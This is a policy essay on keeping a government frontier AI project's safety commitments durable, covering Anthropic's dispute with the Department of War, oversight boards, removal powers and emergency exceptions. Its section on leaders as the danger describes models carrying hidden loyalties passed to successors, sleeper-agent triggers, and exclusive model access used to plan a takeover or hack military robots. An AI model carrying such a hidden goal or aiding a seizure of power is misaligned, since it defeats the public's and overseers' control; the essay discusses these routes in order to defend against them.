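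Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a company can change an internal policy when it becomes burdensome to follow. Earlier versions contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge, and no outsider had to agree to the change. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

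A state project could classify both the new text and the reasons for it, whereas Anthropic published them. Even after the pledge was gone, Anthropic paused some training that summer and delayed its next model in November. A developer can do more than its policy requires, but nobody outside the company could have relied on the pause before it happened.

### Executive orders

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made companies report their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, in an order that also cancelled dozens of Biden's other actions. The most important federal rule on frontier AI had lasted less than 15 months, and Trump could remove it without a vote, hearing or waiting period.

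The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reporting regular, but had not finished it. A final regulation would have been more durable, because an agency must normally publish a proposal to repeal one, take public comments and defend its reasons if someone sues. A government that cannot pass a statute should consider a regulation as an intermediate form.

In December 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told the Senate that he had read secret Justice Department opinions under which a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it and does not need to issue a new one. On that view, the project could ignore the order protecting the board's role without an announced revocation, and the order would stay on the public record.

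### The Anthropic dispute

A contract adds a second party whose consent the government needs, at least in theory. Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, now also called the Department of War, is the best test so far of how much that helps.

In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms of use for its model, Claude, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for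 each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It was hard to reconcile calling Anthropic a danger to national security with forcing it to supply Claude because national security depended on it. Anthropic refused, and on the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company.

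The department's argument is about who controls military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump's politics, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. The department feared that people could die if the model did not carry out instructions during an operation. It also denied wanting either forbidden use. Its spokesman, quoted by WFMD, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that worked without human involvement.

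Anthropic replied that "lawful" was too weak a limit, because AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* quotes his offer to help the department move to another supplier.

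I think the department is right that a private company should not decide which wars or operations are legitimate.

That objection has less force against a limit that both sides accept in advance and that covers a whole category of use. But in practice, the line between such a limit and a challenge to a particular operation was blurred. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, while the government produced evidence that the company had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

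The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused one of the statutes. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable judgement of risk, not hostile intent by the supplier, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The dissenting judge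 thought this statute required malicious intent too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until the court acts, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

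Neither ruling obliges the department to accept the two limits. Judge Lin noted that the department may choose any supplier, and by 1 May it had agreed terms for its classified systems with xAI, Google and six other companies, according to Harris and Cho (2026), in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. A supplier's restriction is therefore weak if its competitors will work without one. The designation also makes it riskier for suppliers to ask for restrictions. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to such a penalty.

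### A framework for suppliers

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which a former Google DeepMind employee drafted for adoption by an AI company, tries to fix some of these weaknesses. It sets two red lines. The company's AI may not select and engage targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, except in defences against incoming missiles. It also may not use bulk data to profile people whom investigators have not already identified based on specific facts, though aggregate research is allowed.

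The most useful provision requires any use that touches either red line to run on the company's own cloud, where the company can monitor the model and suspend it. Customers can run models on isolated networks only for other purposes, and only after the company has removed the abilities needed for targeting and profiling. If a customer insists on "all lawful use", the company asks for the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses are lawful.

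A seven-person review body checks contracts against the red lines, usually within ten business days. It cannot block a contract, and the chief executive can override its findings. Once a year, all the company's AI employees see how many overrides there have been. Leaders who want to change the body's mandate must give those employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings, which makes it hard to dissolve the body quietly just after it objects.

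The framework would still leave the final decision with a chief executive who may want the contract. Employees would see how often leaders had overruled the body, but legal privilege would keep its deliberations confidential, and the public would see nothing. The framework's author also expected the Pentagon not to want any terms. The cloud rule would exclude the company from some classified work, because much of that work runs on isolated networks. The framework is more promising as a draft for legislation, which would apply to every supplier, and the author invites that use.

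A state project can also copy the notice rule. Before removing the board's role in internal deployment, the director would have to give staff and legislators 30 days' notice and attach every safety case the board had rejected.

### Conditions on money

In December 2025, Congress used the annual defence act to withhold a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he gave legislators unedited video of military strikes on suspected drug boats. Forethought sees the act as one practical route for AI rules. Congress could similarly withhold a quarter of a frontier project's computing budget until the board certifies that it has accepted the safety case. Officials who want the money would then have to produce the evidence, and Congress would not need to discover a breach before acting.

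A funding condition fails if the project can get money elsewhere. In October 1984, Congress barred US intelligence agencies from spending funds to support the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. Members of Reagan's National Security Council staff kept the rebels supplied with donations from foreign governments and profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Congress did not learn of the arms sales until late 1986, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six officials involved in the affair.

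A frontier project might get computing power from companies, as the Genesis Mission does. A ban on spending "money from this Act" would not apply to a model that ran on donated chips. The condition should cover internal deployment regardless of where the money or equipment comes from.

### What a statute can and cannot do

Outsiders can sometimes use a statute against the government quickly. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory project on military technology with Elon Musk among its leaders. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires many such committees to open their meetings and records. Three weeks later, a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records (IBTimes UK, *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*, 2026). The groups could not have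 obtained that order if the Pentagon had only broken a promise made in a press statement. But the order only prevents officials from destroying evidence, and the court has yet to decide whether the project broke the law.

No comparable statute governs a frontier AI project. Congress is considering safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting, but CityNews reports no consensus on which ideas could become law. Even a good statute would have several weaknesses.

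Congress can repeal a law that delays an American project. Repeal is normally slow, and a president who supports the law can veto the repeal, but a frightened Congress can act fast. The USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. News that China had built AGI could lead Congress to repeal the law with similar speed.

A court may also refuse to hear a case because the person suing lacks standing. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must show a concrete harm of her own that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Texas, for example, asked a court to block two parts of a 2022 spending act. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Holds PWFA Was Unconstitutionally Enacted* (2026) reports that Texas could challenge the part that gave it duties as an employer, but the trial court held that it had no standing to challenge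 the other, a $20 million appropriation for a pilot programme. A citizen who fears that an untested model might escape would probably lack standing too, because everyone shares that risk and it may never happen.

Secrecy makes standing even harder to establish. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups lacked standing to challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their own communications. The secrecy of the surveillance kept them from proving this. Outsiders who suspect that a classified project skipped the board would have the same problem.

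A statute can help people sue by giving them, by name, a right to a particular document, such as the board's written acceptance. In a 1989 case on the advisory committee act, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who were refused information the act might entitle them to had suffered enough of an injury to sue. The statute should also give the board its own lawyers, although courts may hesitate to settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch. The board's members also need protection against dismissal.

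Anthropic defeated the supply chain risk designation under one statute but lost under another. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed to win under only one. A statute that protects the board should therefore state that no emergency or procurement power overrides it unless Congress expressly names the board's consent.

### Raising the cost of retreat

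Since no legal form is permanent, a government should also make each commitment awkward to abandon. The simplest way is to require the project to publish every change to its deployment rules, so that its leaders cannot weaken a rule and later claim to have followed it. Technical details can go in a classified annex, but the fact that a rule has changed should be public.

Notice is much more useful with a waiting period, which gives opponents time to act before the change takes effect. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the defence department told Congress about Anthropic's designation, but Hegseth had already announced the decision on social media. A report to Congress after the event can lead to a hearing, but 30 days' notice could lead to an injunction or a vote on funding.

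If effective compute grows 15-fold in a year, it grows by about 25% in 30 days, so a project that waits 30 days to relax a mistaken rule could lose noticeable progress. Urgent changes that tighten the rules should therefore take effect at once, and the waiting period should apply only to changes that loosen them.

Forethought's suggestions for a government-led project include sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Such a clause belongs on the project's authority to train models rather than on the board's veto. If the authority expires, the project's leaders have to return to Congress and defend their record, and a deadlock there stops the project. If the veto expires after three years, opponents can end it just by blocking a renewal.

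Withholding funds until the board certifies a safety case also makes caution the default, because no money is released if nobody acts. The condition should apply to money that the project's leaders care about. The board has to issue the certificate, because a director who can certify her own compliance may sign whatever releases the money.

### Should the promise have an exception?

Suppose the board is still examining a safety case when intelligence officers report that a rival state will have AGI within weeks. A rule with no exceptions would require the project to wait. Supporters of an escape clause think that a president who believes the report will order the deployment anyway, and that once leaders have openly broken one rule in an emergency, the others will look optional. They also think that waiting could be more dangerous than deploying if it lets a rival with weaker safeguards take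 the lead. Anthropic's retreat from unilateral pauses rests on a similar concern about competitors. Legislators may also accept a much stricter rule if it includes an escape clause.

Opponents answer that the promise is supposed to hold even when the project's leaders fear a rival. If those leaders decide when the exception applies, the promise amounts to "no internal deployment without the board, unless we think it necessary". Their judgement is likely to be poor, because people building a system tend to overestimate their competitors, as some Manhattan Project scientists did. If two rival projects both have an exception, the first to use it can also give the second a justification for using its own.

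Existing exceptions mostly leave the judgement to the party that made the promise. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Public acknowledgement is better than a silent change, but OpenAI itself would have assessed both the rival and its own response.

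The supply chain statute in the Anthropic case ordinarily entitles a supplier to notice and 30 days to object, but it too has an exception, which lets an agency head delay the notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth invoked urgency, even though the government planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and the D.C. Circuit accepted his judgement.

Waiting periods can also fail if they are loosely drafted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003, it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period.

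The value of an outside judge depends on how often leaders raise false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaders conclude ten times that a rival is about to overtake them, and are right once. If they judge for themselves, they suspend the promise all ten times. An outside panel that judges each claim correctly 90% of the time would grant the real claim with a probability of 0.9 and, on average, 0.9 of the nine false ones, so the promise would be suspended about 1.8 times. The panel would also have a 10% chance of refusing the real emergency, and someone who believes that such a refusal would be catastrophic can reasonably prefer a more lenient panel.

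For a project that a government creates in order to win a race, an exception with an outside judge is probably safer than a flat ban that its leaders expect to break. The exception should not extend to steps that nobody could reverse, such as giving a model access to its own weights and an open internet connection. A clause for the remaining cases could read as follows:

1. The director may ask to begin internal deployment before the board accepts the safety case. She must name the rival, attach the intelligence and explain how this deployment would reduce the threat.
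2. Three judges with security clearances, whom the project's leaders neither choose nor can dismiss, decide within five days. A lawyer with the same clearance argues against the request. If the judges do not decide in time, the answer is no.
3. Permission lasts 30 days and covers one model and a stated list of uses. The monitors, network restrictions and shutdown drills stay in place.
4. The board and the responsible committees of Congress receive the full decision within 24 hours. Within a week, the public learns that an exception is in force and when it ends.
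5. The director can ask for one extension, with new evidence. After that, the duty officer switches the model off unless the board has accepted the safety case. An unused permission lapses.

The opposing lawyer matters because judges who hear only the government tend to agree with it. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of roughly 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Officials amended or withdrew some weak applications before a ruling, which makes the court look more lenient than it was, but for most of that period no one argued against the government. The judges would also depend on the government for nearly all they know about the rival. The office that estimates rivals' progress should therefore send its assessment directly to them, including any dissent among its analysts, so that the director cannot choose which parts they read.

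## Boards, inspectors and limits on the project's own leaders

Checkpoints and emergency exceptions depend on a board that can refuse to let a project continue. A refusal will hold only if the board's members can see the evidence, understand it, and keep their seats after saying no.

### Three nuclear precedents

The United States has supervised its nuclear work through bodies with very different powers. In 1945, the Interim Committee advised the government on how to use the first atomic bombs. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) examines safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether companies may build and run commercial reactors.

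| | Interim Committee | DNFSB | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The war secretary chose the members, with the president's approval | The president nominates five members and the Senate confirms them, with at most three from one party | The same as the DNFSB |
| Expertise | Senior officials and science administrators, with advice from four physicists | Members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and have about 110 staff | The law does not require commissioners to be nuclear experts, but they have a large technical staff |
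| Access | Whatever the project's leaders provided | A legal right to "prompt and unfettered access" | Inspectors at the plants, and applicants who must supply evidence to get a licence |
| Power | Advice | Public recommendations that the energy secretary must answer in writing | Granting, refusing or suspending licences, and fines |

Henry Stimson, the war secretary, chaired the Interim Committee, which advised on a project he was responsible for. On 1 June 1945, the committee recommended using the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Later that month one member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, urged the government to warn Japan first, but nobody had to act on his objection. The Energy Department still has an advisory board of outsiders, which meets quarterly (Edwards, 2026, *DOE Names New Members to Secretary of Energy Advisory Board*). A frontier project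 could use such advice, but a quarterly board would meet too rarely to rule on a halted training run.

Congress gave the DNFSB a stronger position in 1988, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made legislators doubt that the Energy Department could police itself. The board cannot fine the department or set rules for it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), but it has inspectors based at five of the ten sites and publishes their weekly reports. Its most recent formal recommendation, from January 2024, warned that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analysed certain transport accidents, such as a vehicle carrying radioactive material going off a cliff. Finding a gap like that takes technical staff with time and access. The energy secretary must reply to a recommendation but can reject it.

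The board says the department cooperated for most of three decades. In January 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported that the department was slow to answer requests but had not formally refused any. By July, when the board wrote to Congress again, the department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). It had shut the board's staff out of a regular safety call, removed parts of reports from the Nevada test site and withheld schedules for hazardous experiments there. The board could not review equipment that protects nuclear explosives from stray electricity at the Pantex plant in Texas. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the dispute over Nevada was continuing.

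Department officials said some of the material was for internal discussion and some concerned facilities outside the board's remit. Officials do need room to discuss unfinished plans, and the board's remit is limited, but the department decided for itself what fell outside that remit. The energy secretary did not answer the board's letter of complaint, so its only recourse was Congress. This is a bad sign for a frontier project, because the same department runs the Genesis Mission.

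The NRC has less of this problem because a company that withholds evidence does not get a licence. A frontier board should work the same way, with every permission lapsing if the project refuses a request for records or access for more than, say, 48 hours. The board would then not have to sue or wait for a hearing.

Congress also gave the NRC a narrower job than its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), legislators separated the two roles in 1974 because combining them had gone badly. Likewise, the person responsible for reaching AGI in a frontier project should not also decide whether the next step is safe. But the NRC regulates companies, not the government's own weapons programme, so even the strongest of the three bodies has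 never had to refuse a president a project he badly wanted.

### The president's power to dismiss

The law used to let a president dismiss a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said the president had given no cause. Hanson was the first commissioner to be fired this way since the NRC began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

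A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed the legal basis for such protections. Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June, the Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect commissioners. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that voters can hold him responsible only if he controls the people who use that power. The dissenters thought the historical evidence was much less clear and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice.

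The Court ruled only on the Federal Trade Commission, but National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) reads the decision as also covering the NRC. The decision would very probably cover a frontier board too, because a board that overrules the energy secretary interferes with the president's control more directly than a commission that fines a company. A lawyer for the board could still point out that the Court associated executive power with acting against private parties, whereas the board would restrain only the government.

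Congress cannot avoid the problem by keeping the veto for itself. In 1991, the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement that let nine members of Congress veto decisions about Washington's airports.

Board members must still follow the law even if the president can dismiss them. The NRC must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" before it licenses a reactor, and The Regulatory Review predicts that courts will enforce that duty. A frontier board that approved a model without a safety case would likewise violate its statute, even if the president had ordered the approval. But a court could act only if someone with standing learned of the violation and sued, probably after the model was already running.

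### Counting the votes

If Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing board members, it can still make dismissals less useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority.

On a board with n seats where approval takes k votes, n − k + 1 members can block a decision. With five seats, it takes three members to block under a simple majority, but only two if approval requires four votes. A president who wants approval must replace enough opponents to reach k votes:

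| Members opposed | Replacements needed if approval takes three votes | Replacements needed if approval takes four votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | None | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |

The four-vote rule means the president has to replace at most one extra member. The rule is still useful because the Senate has to confirm each new member. If no more than three members can come from one party, at least one of the four votes must also come from outside that party, although a president could choose an independent who agrees with him.

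Requiring four votes instead of a simple majority makes an honest board less likely to approve an unsafe model but more likely to refuse a safe one. Suppose each of the five members judges a safety case correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Under a simple majority, the board would approve about 6% of unsafe models and refuse about 6% of safe ones. If approval takes four votes, it would approve fewer than 1% of unsafe models but refuse 26% of safe ones. That is probably a good trade for an irreversible step, but a simple majority would do for a routine extension of a permission. In practice the members would read the same documents and hear the same briefings, so they would often make the same mistakes, and the stricter rule would help less than these figures suggest.

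The rule for counting empty seats may be even more important. GAO explains that the DNFSB can approve some decisions when three members take part and two of them vote in favour. Suppose a frontier board with this rule votes 3–2 against a model. The president dismisses two of the opponents, the remaining three members vote again, and the model passes 2–1. The Senate has no confirmation vote because the president has not nominated replacements. If the statute instead requires four votes in favour however many seats are empty, the president cannot get a model approved through dismissals alone.

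Empty seats are also more dangerous on a body that gives advice than on one that grants permission. The DNFSB has lacked a quorum since January 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* reported in October 2025 that Patricia Lee was its only remaining member, and its letterhead still listed only her in July 2026. The Spokesman-Review explains that a board like this loses the power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum, so the secretary has nothing he must answer and the weapons plants keep running. By contrast, if a frontier board lost its quorum, the project would have to stop at its next checkpoint.

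A president who wants the project to continue would then have a reason to fill the seats. He might fill them with loyal people, or ask Congress to abolish the board. A Senate dispute over a nominee could also stop a safe project. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, could not issue final decisions for almost a year after Trump fired one member, as National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026) reports. Neglect can also leave seats empty. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) notes that the DNFSB has not had all five members since before the Covid-19 pandemic.

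A statute for a frontier board after *Slaughter* might therefore include these provisions:

1. The president nominates five members with expertise in AI, security or the regulation of dangerous technology. The Senate confirms them, and none may hold shares in an AI company.
2. A member whose term ends stays until a successor arrives. Congress has largely forbidden this for the DNFSB, which made its shortage worse.
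3. An irreversible step needs four votes in favour. An empty seat adds no vote, and nobody may serve as an acting member.
4. If the president dismisses a member, Congress receives the reasons the same day, and any approval in the next 60 days takes effect only after a 30-day wait.

The 30-day wait applies to the project, so the dismissal takes effect at once. A court might still see the wait as a penalty on the president's power to dismiss, but it is easier to defend than a ban on dismissals. The wait would give the Senate and the press time to ask why a member lost her seat just before an important vote.

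### Audit, assessment and decision

The board decides which risks are acceptable, but it needs other people to check compliance and estimate those risks. Suppose a project wants to use a new model internally for 60 days. Internal auditors check the logs and confirm that staff ran every required test. A separate risk team estimates a 2% chance that the model will escape during that time. Even if both reports are correct, the board still has to decide whether a 2% chance is acceptable.

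Hastings-Woodhouse's organisation chart has separate teams for auditing and for assessing risk. The audit team would examine the project's risk management more closely than ordinary government auditors do, and the risk team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. The risk team would also be separate from the staff who try to reduce the risks, because people tend to overrate safeguards they built themselves.

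The space shuttle programme shows how schedule pressure can distort risk estimates. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. An AI project's risk team would have much less engineering data than NASA had, so its estimates should come with a range and a list of the assumptions that could change them most.

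The ruling in *Slaughter* is another reason to keep the jobs apart. The Court left open whether the president must be able to dismiss officials whose only powers are "of an investigative and informative nature" and help Congress make laws. Congress could try to protect the auditors and the risk team by giving them no power to approve or stop anything and having them report directly to Congress. If the president then replaced the whole board, legislators would still receive the same estimate of the danger. No court has tested this design, and the Court expressly avoided defining the limits of executive power, so the board's safeguards should not depend on the design.

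### What outside overseers can see

The project's own auditors can miss things or give in to pressure, so the project also needs overseers elsewhere in government. An inspector general is an official inside an agency who can audit it, obtain its records and receive complaints from its staff. Congress sometimes creates a special inspector general for a single programme that involves several agencies, as it did in 2008 for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A special inspector general would suit a frontier project, which might involve the Energy Department, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and several companies. An inspector general from only one agency could lose track of a decision when it moved elsewhere.

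Congress has its own auditors at the GAO, and its committees control the project's money. Each overseer has some right to see classified work:

| Overseer | Who can remove its head | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency inspector general | The president, who must notify Congress | Most agency records, but the defence secretary can block audits involving intelligence or war plans and must explain this to Congress | Report findings and refer possible crimes to prosecutors |
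| Special inspector general | Usually the president | Records of one programme across agencies, as far as its statute allows | The same |
| GAO | Congress, for reasons set out in law | Most agency records, but the executive branch can withhold some intelligence files | Report to Congress and, in some cases, sue for records |
| Congressional committee | Its chamber of Congress | Reports and briefings. For a few very secret military programmes, only the most senior members hear the details | Hold hearings, demand documents and cut funding |

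Legislators funded the Manhattan Project largely without knowing what it was. In 1944, officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders, who then helped continue the funding but had no technical staff to question what they heard. A statute for a frontier project should name the committees that receive every safety case. It should also give them a few specialists with clearances, because a senator with two hours in a secure room to read a 300-page argument about a model's internals is unlikely to find a flaw in it.

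On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those for the Defense and Energy departments. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. That September, a federal judge found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice requirement therefore gave the inspectors very little protection once a president ignored it.

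If a frontier project loses its inspector general, Congress could let the project's leaders continue under existing permissions but bar them from receiving new ones until the Senate confirms a successor. GAO should also have access from the start, because its head serves a 15-year term and the president cannot dismiss him. GAO cannot stop a model from running, but it can tell Congress if the overseers with that power are gone.

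### When the leaders are the danger

These arrangements work best if the project's leaders share the overseers' basic aim of avoiding disaster. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers leaders who would use the project to seize power, and argues that advanced AI would make this easier in three ways.

The most direct route is to replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person. A project could build such a force unintentionally. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots pass their tests because the tests contain only lawful orders. In a crisis, the head of state gives an unlawful order and some of the robots carry it out.

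A leader could also give models a hidden loyalty to himself, for example by ordering the AI systems that do the project's research to build it into the next model. That model could then pass the loyalty on to the successors it helps to build, until the military adopts a model that nobody suspects. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal appears. These experiments show that a model can hide a goal placed in it on purpose, but not that a loyalty would survive several generations of training or a serious military inspection.

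The remaining route is exclusive access. If only a few people can use the most capable model, they can have it plan a takeover, write propaganda, search for legal loopholes or hack the military's robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out. They could also use their model to hide loyalties that weaker models could not detect.

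Forethought argues from mechanisms and scenarios, since no coup of this kind has happened. All three routes require AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, when the report appeared, and the first two also require institutions to adopt it widely. But a government would have to build its defences before those conditions are met, because a new law will not help much against a leader who already controls the systems that enforce the law.

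### Rules that also bind the leaders

Forethought recommends that developers instruct and train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty or get around security. It also recommends that no single person control enough military systems to stage a coup, and that the armed forces buy these systems from several suppliers.

It is hard to decide what is lawful during a crisis. A president who wants to detain opponents will probably have a legal opinion that permits it. The rule adds little protection if the model defers to the president's lawyers, but if the model relies on its own reading of the law, it has a veto over an elected government and might be wrong. It is easier to defend a narrower rule that has the model refuse a short list of actions, such as using force against the legislature or ignoring a court's final order, and alert people in another branch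 of government. The list would not cover every abuse, but an official would find it hard to argue that any item on it was an ordinary military operation.

Several people should have to approve the most sensitive changes. The US military has a rule like this for nuclear weapons, so that no single officer can launch one. But the president can order a launch alone, because the rule restrains only the people below him. An AI project could make the same mistake if it required two signatures but let one person dismiss both signers, so at least one of them should owe their position to someone else.

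Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can both do something and hide it. For example, the engineer who prepares the training data should not be able to approve it, and the director should not be able to edit the logs of his own requests. Forethought wants security that holds even against senior executives. The following division of duties is one way to apply this:

| Action | Who proposes it | Who must also agree | Who receives the record |
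|---|---|---|---|
| Change whom the model obeys | The head of training | The board, by four votes | Congressional committees and GAO |
| Run a model without its safeguards | The evaluation team | A security officer from another department | The risk team |
| Use more than 5% of the computing power outside the approved plan | The director | The board | The inspector general |
| Move a new model into a military system | The defence secretary | An outside team that has searched it for hidden loyalties | The armed services committees |

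The outside team would need access to the model, the training data and the code, because testing the model's answers alone could miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. The team would also have to use a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that the military received the same model the team had examined.

Forethought also recommends giving several independent groups access to the model's abilities. Congress and the courts could have their own accounts on the project's best model, under rules that the executive branch could not change and with logs it could not read. Congressional staff could use the model to search thousands of procurement records for a hidden military programme, and officials would know that their opponents had an equally good tool. Wider access gives spies more ways to get in, so the other branches should use the model remotely and never hold its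 weights. A president who controls the data centre could still disconnect them, but that would be a visible warning.

Forethought accepts that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could first remove many of these rules. But he would have to begin while other people could still resist, and each removal would give them a reason to. Some leaders may also consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arises.

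### One project or several

Forethought advises governments not to put all frontier AI into one project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. The main argument for centralising is that a project without domestic competitors can pause more easily. The government could also protect one set of weights more closely than several, and overseers would have only one organisation to inspect.

A single project, however, concentrates risk. A bad safety method would affect every frontier model in the country, with no competing laboratory to notice the mistake. One successful spy could steal all of the project's work. Other governments might see the project as a bid for military dominance and speed up their own, potentially replacing a domestic race with a more dangerous international one. Whoever controlled the project would have no domestic rival with a comparable model.

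People disagree about whether having one project or several makes a seizure of power less likely, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the leader of any project has a 5% chance of trying to seize power. If there is one project and no rivals, an attempt succeeds 60% of the time, so the risk is 5% × 60% = 3%. With three projects, three leaders might try, but rivals with similar models reduce the chance of success to 10%. The risk is then about 3 × 5% × 10% = 1.5%. Three projects are safer than one as long as an attempt has less than a 20% chance of success. Someone who thinks that one of the three would quickly outpace the others should expect a higher success rate, and may reasonably prefer one closely supervised project.

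In a public-private design, two or three companies would continue to train models, while the government would protect their data centres, run the tests and have to consent at each checkpoint. Neither an official nor a chief executive could misuse a model without the other side's help. The design fails if the two sides collude or if one becomes afraid of the other. Now that the government has designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a company might hesitate to refuse an official who could do the same to it.

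In a multinational design, several allied countries would own the project and vote on how to use it. Intelsat, an organisation that 11 countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a possible template. The United States began with about 61% of the votes but needed some of its partners' support for major decisions. A similar rule would let the United States lead an AI project while giving other governments a chance to object if a president used the models against his own citizens. Their veto would do little if all the chips were in the United States, because the president could seize them.

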